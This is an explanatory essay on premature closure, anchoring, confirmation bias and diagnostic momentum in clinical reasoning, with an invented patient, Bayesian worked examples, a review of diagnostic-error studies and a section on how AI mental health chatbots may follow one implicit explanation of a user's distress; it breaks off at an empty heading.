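# Premature closure in clinical reasoning and what it implies for AI mental health tools

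## What premature closure is and how a case formulation works

Premature closure is an error in clinical reasoning in which a clinician accepts an explanation of a patient's trouble before checking it adequately, and stops considering others. Most research on it comes from general medicine, where a scan or biopsy may later show that the first explanation was wrong. Mental health care has few such tests, and psychiatrists and psychotherapists rely largely on what people tell them. Besides a diagnosis, they often use a case formulation to plan help, which is an account of how one person's difficulties arose and what keeps them going. Clinicians can also settle on a formulation too early. People now describe their low mood or panic to chatbots, and a similar problem may arise there, because any advice a chatbot gives will suit some explanations better than others.

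Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, describes a case that shows how the error happens. A 44-year-old man came to hospital with two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy suggested vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors made that their provisional diagnosis and started steroids and a second drug, and he felt better. Over the following months his scans got worse, but by then the notes no longer called the diagnosis provisional, and the doctors no longer thought of it that way. Four months after his first visit he came back confused and struggling with language, and a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Newman-Toker thinks it was reasonable to make vasculitis the working diagnosis and to treat it. The doctors probably went wrong later, by reading too much into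 his improvement. Steroids also relieve the swelling around brain tumours, so feeling better on them was little evidence of which disease he had.

### Five errors with one patient

Writers on diagnosis use several related terms, often loosely, and an invented patient can help separate them. Dana is 29 and sees her family doctor after six weeks of low mood and bad sleep. She starts by saying she thinks she's depressed. Two years ago she had ten days when she slept three hours a night, felt wonderful, and spent her savings on a business that never opened. She doesn't mention this because she remembers it as a good time, not an illness. But it matters because it suggests bipolar disorder, in which depressions alternate with periods of abnormally high mood and energy.

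Suppose the doctor decides within five minutes that Dana has depression and asks nothing more that could count against that diagnosis. This is premature closure because the doctor stops without checking, and it would still be premature closure if Dana turned out to have ordinary depression.

In anchoring, the doctor gives early information too much weight and adjusts too little when more arrives. Here Dana does mention the ten days, but the doctor moves only from "certainly depression" to "almost certainly depression". Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, place anchoring at this first weighing of information, and point out that even irrelevant anchors, such as random numbers, can shift people's estimates. Anchoring can also have the opposite effect to closure, and an anchored doctor might question Dana for an hour.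 According to Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, people who revise their opinions too slowly collect more information than they need.

Confirmation bias is seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis the doctor already holds. Dana's doctor, suspecting depression, asks about guilt, appetite and crying, and when Dana says she has been restless and irritable, attributes that to depression too. *How psychiatrists think* (2009) suggests that this may be the most common cognitive error in psychiatry, because so many psychiatric findings can be read two ways. Its example is a woman who is losing weight but reports eating 3,000 calories a day. A doctor who believes her may suspect coeliac disease, while one who already suspects anorexia can dismiss her report as unreliable.

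Diagnostic momentum usually involves more than one clinician, or at least more than one entry in the record. Dana's doctor writes "probable depression" in a referral letter, the clinic enters "depression", and a year later a therapist reads "long-standing depression". The diagnosis now seems more certain, although nobody has added any evidence. Treatment can also make a provisional diagnosis seem confirmed. *How psychiatrists think* describes a psychiatrist who starts a trial of antipsychotic medication on a provisional diagnosis of psychosis. No further symptoms appear, and the psychiatrist takes their absence as proof that the drug is working.

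To an observer, a lack of knowledge looks like premature closure. A doctor who has never learned that people with bipolar disorder often seek help while depressed won't think to ask about high energy. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* raises the possibility that an influential earlier review of experts' errors mistook gaps in knowledge for premature closure, since its reviewers had less detail about the doctors' reasoning.

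The published definitions don't separate these biases very well. UCSF CODEX's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a 2025 primer for clinicians, distinguishes anchoring from premature closure in its text but gives them a single shared definition in its table. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* includes "anchoring to early perceptions" in its description of closure. The cases themselves are part of the difficulty. Dana's opening remark is both an early piece of information that could act as an anchor and a hypothesis that could set off a one-sided search. Martínez and Martínez argue that a researcher who doesn't know what the doctor suspected beforehand can't tell from the final diagnosis which of the two happened. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) found that physicians could not agree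 on which biases were present in a case, and that they identified twice as many when the outcome implied a diagnostic error. That alone is reason to treat any count of premature closure cases with some suspicion.

### Why clinicians guess early and why they have to stop

Good clinicians start forming opinions before they have gathered all the facts. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) describes studies from the 1970s in which physicians and students interviewed people playing patients and thought aloud as they went. Both groups came up with one or a few hypotheses early in the encounter and then gathered information to confirm or refute them. The physicians' advantage lay in the quality of their hypotheses, but a good performance on one case did not predict performance on the next, even within a specialty.

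Clinicians use each hypothesis to decide what else to look for. If Dana has bipolar disorder, she should have had periods of high energy in the past, so the doctor has a reason to ask about them. In easy cases, experienced doctors may simply recognise the pattern without explicitly testing hypotheses. But Elstein and Schwarz note that the right answer to a complex problem is often missing from the first set of hypotheses, and that a clinician who quickly commits to one of them will find it harder to rethink the problem.

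The remedy can't be to keep investigating indefinitely, either, because appointments end, tests carry their own risks, and a patient in distress needs help before every rare possibility has been ruled out. More investigation also doesn't reliably bring more knowledge. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* (Willis, 2026) describes a 42-year-old woman with a six-month cough whose doctors order a chest X-ray and blood tests, have her keep a diary of her breathing, and try two treatments. None of it narrows the possibilities much. Then someone asks whether the cough varies, and she says it gets worse with exercise and cold air, which points strongly to asthma. Her doctors had kept investigating for weeks, but with tests that could barely separate one explanation from another.

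### What another question is worth

The difference between a useful question and a merely reassuring one is easiest to see with numbers. Every number in the Dana example is invented. Suppose that of the people who come to this doctor with low mood, 80% have depression without bipolar disorder, 20% have bipolar disorder, and nobody has anything else.

The doctor first asks Dana whether she is sleeping badly, and she says yes. Suppose 75% of people with either disorder would say the same. Of 100 such patients, 15 of the 20 with bipolar disorder and 60 of the 80 with depression say yes. Bipolar disorder accounts for 15 of those 75 patients, or 20%, so its probability hasn't changed. Yet Dana's answer feels like progress toward a diagnosis, because poor sleep is expected in depression.

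Now the doctor asks whether she has ever had several days of unusually high energy while needing little sleep. Suppose 70% of people with bipolar disorder say yes, and 10% of people without it do.

| Of 100 people with low mood | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Depression without bipolar disorder | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Everyone | 22 | 78 | 100 |

If Dana says yes, the probability of bipolar disorder rises to 14 out of 22, or about 64%. If she says no, it falls to 6 out of 78, or about 8%.

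This is Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is how often a finding occurs under one hypothesis divided by how often it occurs under the other. For the sleep question the ratio is 75/75, or 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged. For a yes to the energy question it is 70/10, or 7, so odds of 1 to 4 become 7 to 4. Crupi (2009) points out that a finding can strongly support a hypothesis even when it is unlikely under that hypothesis, as long as it is even less likely under the alternative.

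Willis measures the same thing as a reduction in uncertainty, using entropy, which is zero when one diagnosis is certain and grows as the diagnoses become closer to equally likely. (Entropy is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign changed.) The doctor starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about Dana. A no to the energy question lowers that to 0.39, but a yes raises it to 0.95, because 64 to 36 is closer to an even split than 20 to 80. Averaged over both answers, the energy question removes about 0.21 bits, and the sleep question removes none. So a good question can leave the doctor less sure, which may be partly why people who dislike uncertainty don't ask it.

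Whether to ask at all depends on what the doctor would do with the answer. Mandell (2026), in *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, gives the usual rule: test only if the result will affect what happens to the patient, now or later. He also gives a formula for the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile. If B is the benefit of treating someone who has the condition and R is the harm of treating someone who doesn't, the threshold is

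p = R / (B + R)

Suppose the doctor is deciding whether to send Dana to a psychiatrist before starting an antidepressant, and the benefit of referring someone with bipolar disorder is three times the harm of referring someone without it. The threshold for referral is then a probability of 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. At 20%, the doctor wouldn't refer her. The energy question is worth asking because a yes would raise the probability well above the threshold, while a no would leave it well below. Neither answer to the sleep question could change the plan.

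The same arithmetic shows when to stop asking questions. If the doctor had started from a 2% chance of bipolar disorder, even a yes would have raised it only to 12.5%, and Dana would have gone home with the same prescription. With these numbers, the energy question can change the decision only when the starting probability is between about 5% and 50%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes the general version, with a lower threshold below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and an upper one above which the doctor should treat without testing. If asking the question has a downside, such as taking time or distressing the patient, the range in which it is worth asking gets narrower.

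Clinicians seldom have such figures, as Mandell acknowledges, and Elstein and Schwarz thought that probably only a minority used Bayes's theorem in daily practice. A more serious limitation is that the example includes only two explanations. If Dana's low mood comes from an underactive thyroid, no answer to either question can reveal that, because the calculation just divides 100% between two wrong diagnoses. She could also have two conditions at once. The formula helps a clinician choose between the explanations on the list, but not work out what is missing from it.

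### Is premature closure itself a bias?

Many authors class premature closure as a cognitive bias. The UCSF primer does, and *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* attributes it to time pressure and to the patient's or doctor's discomfort with uncertainty. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, reject the classification. They had found that medical students who met a misleading detail early in a written case spent less time on the whole case, and they argue that premature closure results from people's confidence in an early, biased hypothesis. "The biasing information is the culprit, not premature closure," they write. They think people are vulnerable because they don't know which findings separate diseases that look alike. They concede that confirmation bias could also explain the faster reading.

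Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, agrees that premature closure is a convenient label for a process that ends in a wrong diagnosis, and argues that there may be no bias to explain. The students couldn't have known that the detail was meant to mislead them, so they treated it as one more clinical finding. It did make the wrong diagnosis more probable, and a machine applying Bayes's theorem would have shifted in the same direction. The order of the information is a problem for this argument because it should make no difference to such a machine. Norman admits that his account doesn't predict a difference between early and late placement, but replies that the difference was small.

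*A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, which reconstructs 30 emergency department cases, counts premature closure as a separate bias and finds it in ten of them. It also records the order in which the biases appeared, with anchoring at an average position of 1.7 and premature closure at 3.9. This fits the idea that closure tends to follow from something earlier, though the positions depend on the kind of after-the-fact labelling that Zwaan and colleagues found unreliable.

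Going by Dana's numbers, both sides could be right about different doctors. Suppose one doctor wrongly believes that Dana's chance of bipolar disorder is 2%. Given that estimate, the threshold rule says it is correct not to ask about high energy. Another doctor would estimate 20% if asked and knows the question is worth a minute, but skips it because the waiting room is full. This doctor has a sound estimate but stops too early. The first doctor needs better knowledge or a better first guess, and a reminder to pause may not help, since reconsidering the case with the same wrong belief would lead to the same answer. The reminder might help the second doctor. The diagnosis alone won't show which error a doctor made, but a stated probability might, and Newman-Toker proposes that clinicians attach one, from 1% to 99%, to every diagnosis they record.

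Norman (2016) concluded that researchers can induce biases in experiments, but that how much biases contribute to diagnostic errors in practice is not well established. Elstein and Schwarz thought expert reasoning was very likely to be right in most cases.

### Diagnosis and case formulation

A diagnosis places a person in a category with other people, and it is useful to the extent that it predicts how the problem will develop and respond to treatment. In psychiatry, those predictions are often imprecise. Macneil, Hasty and colleagues (2012) note in *Is diagnosis enough to guide interventions in mental health?* that two people can share a diagnosis but few or no symptoms. A case formulation is an attempt to explain why this person has this problem now, which the diagnosis leaves unanswered.

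Macneil and colleagues describe a popular way of building a case formulation, the "Five Ps". For Dana it might go like this. The *presenting* problem is that she can't get through a working day. A *predisposing* factor is her mother's long depressions, and the *precipitating* event was the end of a relationship in the spring. The *perpetuating* factors, which keep the problem going, are that she stays in bed and cancels on her friends, so nothing happens that might lift her mood. The *protective* factors are a sister who rings every evening and a job she likes. In this formulation, a loss led Dana to withdraw and the withdrawal now keeps her mood low, so the obvious plan is to get her doing things again.

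In another formulation, Dana had an episode of abnormally high mood two years ago. The debts she ran up during it strained the relationship until it ended, and her present depression is the latest phase of a recurring illness. The mother, the break-up, the cancelled evenings and the sister also fit this formulation, but it leads to a quite different plan.

No laboratory test can show which of the two accounts is right. *How psychiatrists think* notes that a doctor diagnoses an underactive thyroid from a blood test, whereas a psychiatric diagnosis depends partly on the psychiatrist's judgement of whether the distress or impairment is "clinically significant". A formulation is even harder to test this way, because it makes claims about causes in one person's life. New information can count against it, as can the failure of a plan that should have worked if the formulation were right. A plan's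 success is weak evidence if the same plan would also have helped under the rival account. This is why textbooks describe formulations as hypotheses. *Using a Clinical Formulation to Understand Psychological Distress* calls formulation an iterative process, open to revision throughout assessment and treatment. It is also an open question whether two clinicians would write the same formulation for Dana.

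Formulation doesn't usually replace diagnosis. In *Psychiatrists' understanding and use of psychological formulation*, Mohtashemi, Stevens and colleagues (2016) interviewed twelve psychiatrists, who saw formulation as an addition to diagnosis and turned to it when a case was risky or complex. Training guidance can also discourage tentativeness. *Diagnostic formulation* quotes instructions from the Institute of Psychiatry to always specify a provisional diagnosis, however uncertain the case. There are good practical reasons for this, but diagnostic momentum can start once a label is written down.

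A formulation also differs from most medical diagnoses in that the client may come to share it. Therapists often build it with the client, and Macneil and colleagues regard a shared understanding as one of its main benefits. In a study they describe of people in therapy for psychosis, most said the formulation had given them more hope and understanding, while some found it saddening or worrying. Sharing a formulation can also affect the evidence for it, whereas a tumour grows regardless of what the patient believes. Once Dana has accepted that withdrawal is her problem, she may start to notice and report the days that fit, and her agreement can then look like independent support for an idea she got from her therapist.

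### AI mental health tools

An AI mental health tool is a conversational system that people use for emotional support, assessment or therapy. The term covers systems built for the purpose as well as general-purpose chatbots when someone talks to them about, for example, their panic attacks. Many of these conversations never involve a diagnosis, but premature closure can still arise in them. Suppose Dana types that she lies awake and can't face her friends, and the chatbot suggests planning one small enjoyable activity a day. That advice is sensible if the first formulation is right, but could miss the main problem if the second is. If the next five replies encourage her to do more and ask how the activities went, the conversation is following one explanation of her trouble, and nothing in it would reveal the ten days. We can call that explanation an *implicit formulation*, meaning the account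 of a person's difficulties that would have to be true for the advice to make sense. Using the term doesn't require any claim about what, if anything, the system believes. *An Iterative and Collaborative End-to-End Methodology Applied to Digital Mental Health* lists premature closure among the main biases affecting diagnosis by clinicians. Extending it to a chatbot's replies is an inference from how advice works, not an experimental result. An implicit formulation may even be harder to correct than a stated one. If a doctor tells Dana she has depression, she can object, look it up or ask what else it could be, but a chatbot that only suggests activities gives her no explanation to question.

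## What records of past diagnostic errors show

A study of 100 errors in internal medicine did much to establish premature closure as a leading cause of misdiagnosis. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, gathered the cases from quality assurance work, voluntary reports and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety of the errors involved injury, and 33 patients died. The researchers reviewed each record, interviewed the clinicians where they could, and listed everything that seemed to have contributed to the error.

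Seven of the 100 errors were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the researchers counted 548 contributing factors, or about six per case. System-related factors, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, played a part in 65% of the errors, and cognitive factors played a part in 74%. Many errors involved both. The classification divides cognitive factors into faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis, which means drawing the wrong conclusion from the information or failing to verify it. Faulty knowledge was uncommon, and premature closure, a type of faulty synthesis, was the most common single cause.

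The cases involved about six factors each on average, so the records don't show that premature closure alone caused most of the errors. Most of the errors in the sample hurt someone, and the sample includes no correct diagnoses for comparison.

### Why the counts disagree

In later studies, the share of errors involving premature closure ranges from about a tenth to more than half. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, Frey, Braun and colleagues (2023) applied a version of Graber's classification to errors in simulated cases instead of patient records. They gave 24 physicians, most of them from Germany or the United States, five hormonal cases on an online platform that logged which test results each doctor opened. The doctors got 52 of 111 cases wrong. The researchers assigned each error one main cause, which was premature closure in nine cases (17%). Doctors more often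 mistook one disease for a similar or more common one (23%). In one of the nine premature closure cases, a doctor diagnosed migraine in a patient whose adrenal glands were causing high blood pressure, without opening any laboratory results or scans. In *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, some of the same researchers had earlier applied a similar scheme to 304 wrong answers and attributed 10% to premature closure, even though they counted confirmation bias as part of it.

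Studies that ask doctors to recall their own errors give very different figures for premature closure. Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, asked 130 physicians to recall their most memorable error and say which of ten biases had affected it. Premature closure came second at 58.5%, just behind anchoring. Kunitomo, Harada and Watari (2022), in *Cognitive biases encountered by physicians in the emergency room*, asked 387 doctors about the same ten biases, and premature closure was not among the four most common, so its figure was below 11.4%. They suggest that their respondents remembered cases they had struggled with, in which they were unlikely to have stopped thinking early.

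Differences between the questionnaires may explain more of the gap. Doctors in the first survey named about three biases per error, while those in the second seem to have named only one each, since the percentages add up to roughly 100. The second questionnaire also defined anchoring as sticking to one's first idea "without considering other possibilities", which is close to what most authors mean by premature closure, so a doctor who had stopped looking for alternatives could reasonably have chosen either.

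| Study | Errors | Who named the cause | Causes per error | Premature closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graber and colleagues | 100 real cases | Researchers | About 6 | Most common single cause |
| *Diagnostic errors by medical students* | 304 simulated cases | Researchers | 1 | 10% |
| Frey and colleagues | 52 simulated cases | Researchers | 1 | 17% |
| Watari and colleagues | 130 remembered cases | The doctors themselves | About 3 | 58.5% |
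| Kunitomo and colleagues | 387 remembered cases | The doctors themselves | Apparently 1 | Below 11.4% |

Estimates of how often gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors vary just as much. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, which examined closed malpractice claims, reports that they contributed to 48% of 181 errors, and failures of judgement to 79%. The reviewers knew the outcome of the litigation. A gap in knowledge can look like premature closure, so the difference between the two teams' estimates may partly reflect how they classified similar errors.

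### Reviewers who know the outcome

Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues (2012), in *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm*, reviewed the records of 247 patients with breathlessness in five Dutch hospitals, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Studies that collect only errors can't show how often the same reasoning leads to a correct diagnosis. Experienced internists looked for faults at every step, from taking the history to checking the final diagnosis. Some of the faults they found look very much like premature closure. One doctor had not ordered a blood test for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs), although the symptoms called for it, and explained, "I already had a diagnosis for the patient."

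The reviewers found at least one fault in 163 records (66%), but a diagnostic error in only 34 (14%). There were faults in 28 of the 34 cases with an error (82%) and in 135 of the 213 cases without one (63%). This gives a likelihood ratio, the measure used earlier for Dana, of about 1.3, so the presence of a fault is only weak evidence that the diagnosis was wrong. Someone who had looked only at the errors would have found faulty reasoning in most of them and might well have blamed it. The number of faults was more informative, averaging 4.7 in cases with an error and 1.9 in cases without.

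Some patients escaped harm because the treatment for the wrong diagnosis also helped with the one the doctor had missed. The reviewers often disagreed. When two of them read the same 25 records, their agreement on whether there was any fault had a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers read the records months after discharge, often knowing the outcome. The researchers thought hindsight had little effect, because most of the faults they found were in cases that ended well.

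In the experiment on recognising biases mentioned earlier, Zwaan and colleagues tested the effect of hindsight directly. They recruited 37 physicians from a society devoted to improving diagnosis, who should have been unusually good at spotting biases. Each read eight ambiguous case workups and picked the biases present from a list. The researchers varied the endings so half of the cases implied a correct diagnosis and half an incorrect one. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They picked each bias on the list between 73% and 125% more often when the diagnosis seemed wrong.

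A bad outcome is some evidence of bad reasoning, and a reviewer whose chart has little detail might be right to use it. These reviewers had the workup in front of them, so the outcome should have added much less. Their agreement on individual biases was hardly better than chance, with kappas from 0 to 0.044. This disagreement seems to me a more serious problem than hindsight, because researchers could hide the outcome from reviewers, but getting them to agree is harder.

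The two coders in Frey and colleagues' study agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.79. They worked from one set of definitions and had each doctor's explanation and a log of what the doctor had opened. Their agreement shows that two people can learn to apply the label consistently, but not whether what they labelled caused the error.

Even when reviewers apply the label "premature closure" consistently, it may only redescribe a wrong diagnosis. Any doctor who settles on the wrong disease has stopped before reaching the right one, so a reviewer can apply the label to almost any error without knowing how the doctor was thinking. For closure to explain errors, reviewers must also be able to look for it in correct diagnoses and find it less often there. The endocrinology data allow a rough check. Doctors who got a case right had opened a median of five of the ten test results, compared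 with four for those who got it wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups rated their confidence at 8 out of 10. The doctors who were right spent longer on the results, about 250 seconds compared with 199. So stopping early, at least as measured by the number of tests opened, did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

I don't think this makes the term useless. The doctor who diagnosed migraine without opening any results had plainly stopped before checking, and we would know that even if migraine had been the right answer. But few patient records log which results a doctor opened, and Al Essa and colleagues similarly complain that the literature often assumes closure instead of observing it.

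### A triage note that mentioned heart failure

Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring what doctors do instead of how they reason. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, used records of 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who came in short of breath. Heart failure could explain the breathlessness, but so could a pulmonary embolism, which is dangerous and needs different treatment.

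Before the doctor sees such a patient, a triage nurse enters a reason for the visit. The entry was usually something like "shortness of breath", but in 4.1% of visits it also mentioned heart failure. Every patient in the study already had that diagnosis, so the mention gave the doctor little new information. Ly and colleagues compared visits with and without it, adjusting for age, other illnesses, the severity of the heart failure and several risk factors for embolism. They also compared visits to the same doctor, so a doctor's habit of testing everyone or no one couldn't explain the result.

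| Adjusted result | Note mentions heart failure | Note doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Blood test commonly used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row matters most because it shows that the two groups had nearly the same rate of embolism by 30 days. If the patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had really had fewer embolisms, their doctors would have been right to test less, which would be the sensible use of a clue that Norman describes. Given the similar rates, the doctors were probably slower to find embolisms that were already there.

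That reading has some weak points. The patients whose nurses mentioned heart failure had more severe heart failure and fewer risk factors for embolism than the others, and the nurses may have noticed things that never reached the record. Patients who blamed their heart may also have told the doctor so, in which case the note itself had no effect. The 30-day comparison is imprecise, and the true rate in the labelled group could be about a fifth lower. That would probably not explain the whole drop in testing, which was about a third, although doctors who test only above some threshold would not necessarily reduce testing in proportion to risk.

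The harm is also hard to gauge. About 4,400 visits had the label, so the gap in emergency department diagnoses comes to roughly seven patients, and Ly and colleagues don't know whether the delays made anyone worse off. They expect anchoring to explain only a small part of delayed diagnosis overall. Nearly all the patients were men, and their average age was 72.

I still find this the most convincing of the record studies, because no reviewer had to decide whether anyone was biased. However, it is evidence about anchoring, and premature closure is only one possible result of anchoring. The records don't show whether doctors who ordered no test had judged an embolism unlikely or never considered it. Those who tested 15 minutes later were evidently still considering other diagnoses. The result would also fit diagnostic momentum, since the diagnosis seems to have gained credibility as it passed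 from a nurse's note to a doctor.

### Missed and delayed diagnoses in mental health care

All of these studies come from general medicine. In mental health, the closest equivalent to the triage note is diagnostic overshadowing, in which clinicians attribute symptoms of a physical illness to a psychiatric diagnosis the patient already has. Scott and Crock (2020), in *Diagnostic error*, give the example of a woman with long-standing anorexia and post-traumatic stress disorder who came in with weight loss, abdominal pain and diarrhoea. She had Crohn's disease, but her clinician blamed an irritable bowel and laxative misuse, giving too little weight to occasional rectal bleeding and a blood test that suggested inflammation. The example shows how overshadowing works, but not how often it happens.

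It can also happen to patients with no earlier psychiatric label. One of the simulated patients in the endocrinology study had a lung cancer that raised cortisol levels, and two of the sixteen doctors who got the case wrong appear to have answered "depression". Depression can be part of that illness, so they may have correctly recognised a symptom and stopped there.

Old diagnoses can stay in records without much support. Scott and Crock report that among older patients with a listed diagnosis of dementia, Parkinson's disease, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease, between 11% and 40% of the diagnoses don't meet accepted criteria. Some of those patients may have the disease but poor notes, so the figure is at best an upper limit on how many diagnoses are wrong. We can't tell from it whether the first clinician settled on a diagnosis too early or later ones failed to check.

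Delayed recognition of bipolar disorder is harder still to interpret. Suppose Dana had her first depression at 19, her ten days of high energy at 27, and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder at 33. A researcher could call that a delay of 14 years, but for the first eight she had never had a high period, so no doctor could have found one. After that, she might have stayed away from doctors for a few years, or told a doctor who asked about high energy that she'd had none, because she remembered those days as a good time. Only visits at which a doctor settled on depression without asking about high periods would count as premature closure, and the length of the delay doesn't show how many of those there were.

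Dana's notes might not settle the question either. In the Dutch study, 12% of the faults whose cause the researchers could classify were things doctors said they had done but not written down. The problem could well be worse in psychiatry, where most of the examination is conversation. If her notes don't include anything about high energy, perhaps nobody asked about it, or somebody did and didn't write down that she said no.

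The design Ly and colleagues used would suit diagnostic overshadowing quite well. Researchers could take patients with abdominal pain who all have a psychiatric diagnosis on file, and compare those whose triage note mentions the diagnosis with those whose note doesn't. They could then count the tests each group received and the physical illnesses found later. Studies of bipolar disorder lack an equally independent endpoint. The later diagnosis usually rests on another clinician's judgement, reached through much the same kind of conversation, so counting the years before it as a delay assumes that the second clinician was right.

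## Experiments on how clinicians stop searching and seek confirmation

Al Essa and colleagues, who argue that premature closure is not itself a bias, tried to observe it directly by writing cases whose correct answers they knew in advance. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates twelve short cases. Each case had three versions, with a misleading detail at the beginning, at the end or left out, and every student read four cases in each version. In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer with cirrhosis of the liver has pain in his upper abdomen, and the history mentions an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. The researchers counted the answer "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error caused by that detail.

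| Misleading detail | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors matching the detail | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 seconds |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 seconds |

Reading times can help show how the detail misleads students. Students torn between two diseases should slow down to weigh one against the other, while those who settle on the disease it suggests and lose interest in the rest should speed up. Students who met the detail early read about 11% faster than those who never met it, a difference of about eight seconds in a 150-word case. The difference was largest, about 16%, for the physical examination, which came on the next screen after the history. The students therefore don't seem to have been hesitating between two diseases.

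But confirmation bias could have the same effect, as Al Essa and colleagues concede. A student who suspects prostate cancer and reads on only to check for it can skim everything irrelevant to cancer, so reading times can't show whether the student was seeking confirmation or had stopped looking. The researchers also compare only the averages for each version, so we don't know whether the fastest readers were the ones who got the cases wrong.

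The results from students who read the detail at the end also make it harder to explain the errors mainly by premature closure. These students had little or nothing left to skip, yet they made nearly as many errors matching the detail as students who read it early, and the two groups' accuracy did not reliably differ. The late group's reading time was exactly halfway between those of the other two groups, so the claim that only an early detail speeds up reading is weaker than it sounds.

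The instructions probably made the students more suggestible. Al Essa and colleagues told them to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, because "the first impression is often correct". Every student read the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain the differences between versions, but they may have enlarged them. The students also scored only 0.27 when nothing misled them, so many of them presumably had no firm idea of the right diagnosis for the misleading detail to displace.

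### A wrong diagnosis from the family doctor

Doctors usually have to ask for information instead of reading it off a screen. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) had 156 medical students in Basel each assess a talking mannequin that simulated a man having a heart attack. When a student asked why he had come, he said he had rung his family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three scripts, which differed only in whether he said the doctor had called it an emergency, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism.

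Of the students given no diagnosis from the family doctor, 92% recognised the heart attack, compared with 27% of those given the wrong one, 60% of whom answered "pulmonary embolism". Meyer and colleagues then repeated the trial with 44 physicians, of whom 95% were right when given no diagnosis and 65% when given the wrong one. They stopped this second part at about half the planned size because the difference was already clear, and trials stopped early for this reason tend to overstate the effect. Even so, 21 of the 23 physicians given the wrong diagnosis either named a heart attack or ordered the electrocardiogram that would probably have revealed it, compared with 28 of the 52 students.

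People who heard the wrong diagnosis asked about as many questions as people who heard none. The students' median was seven in both groups, although the misled students had five minutes instead of four. The physicians' median was eleven in the misled group and ten in the other. Misled students who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to get the diagnosis right. Before the exercise, all the students had listed the typical symptoms of a heart attack, but those who listed the feel and spread of the pain were no more likely to ask the patient about them. Many of these students had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it, which complicates the view that errors come mainly from ignorance.

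They didn't do much to confirm the embolism either, with a median of one question or examination specific to it. They seem to have adopted the family doctor's conclusion without testing it much, which resembles diagnostic momentum more than a one-sided search.

Students who heard the correct diagnosis behaved similarly. They asked only five questions, fewer than the students who had heard nothing, and 94% were right. Relying on another doctor's word did no harm here because the other doctor was correct. Referring doctors are presumably right much more often in practice than they were in this trial, so we can't use its error rates to estimate how often trusting them does harm.

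### Who changes their mind

Eva, Link and colleagues (2010), in *Swapping Horses Midstream*, showed 256 practising physicians a video of a patient with possible coronary heart disease. The physicians gave their impression halfway through and a final diagnosis at the end. They were more likely to change their diagnosis if they had less experience, if their first impression was something other than heart disease, or if they didn't ask about previous heart trouble. Their certainty halfway through, the hypotheses they generated and the further information they wanted made no difference.

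Changing an impression was often a mistake. According to a summary on ALiEM, an emergency medicine education site, 66% of the more experienced physicians and 55% of the less experienced had correctly suspected heart disease by the midpoint. The two groups moved from a wrong impression to the right one about equally often, but the less experienced physicians more often abandoned a correct one. Making clinicians more willing to change their minds would therefore improve accuracy only if they changed more often when they were wrong than when they were right.

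Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, did find that doctors' certainty was linked to how they sought and judged information. In one experiment, 248 family doctors in England gave a first diagnosis from a short description, rated their certainty from 0 to 10, and could then request up to seven more items of information. With each extra point of certainty, doctors requested about 8% fewer items and rated them as about half a point more supportive of their first diagnosis. More certain doctors were also less likely to change that diagnosis, as in an earlier experiment with 194 doctors.

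The conflict with Eva and colleagues may come partly from the materials. Kourtidis and colleagues deliberately wrote items that gave little information about the diagnosis, so the doctors with most reason to change were those who had already doubted their first answer. Some of the favourable reading was also reasonable. Doctors who had diagnosed something minor rated the items about two points more supportive than did doctors who had diagnosed something serious, but the items included findings such as a normal electrocardiogram, which is some evidence for a pulled muscle over heart disease.

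### The same symptom under two diagnoses

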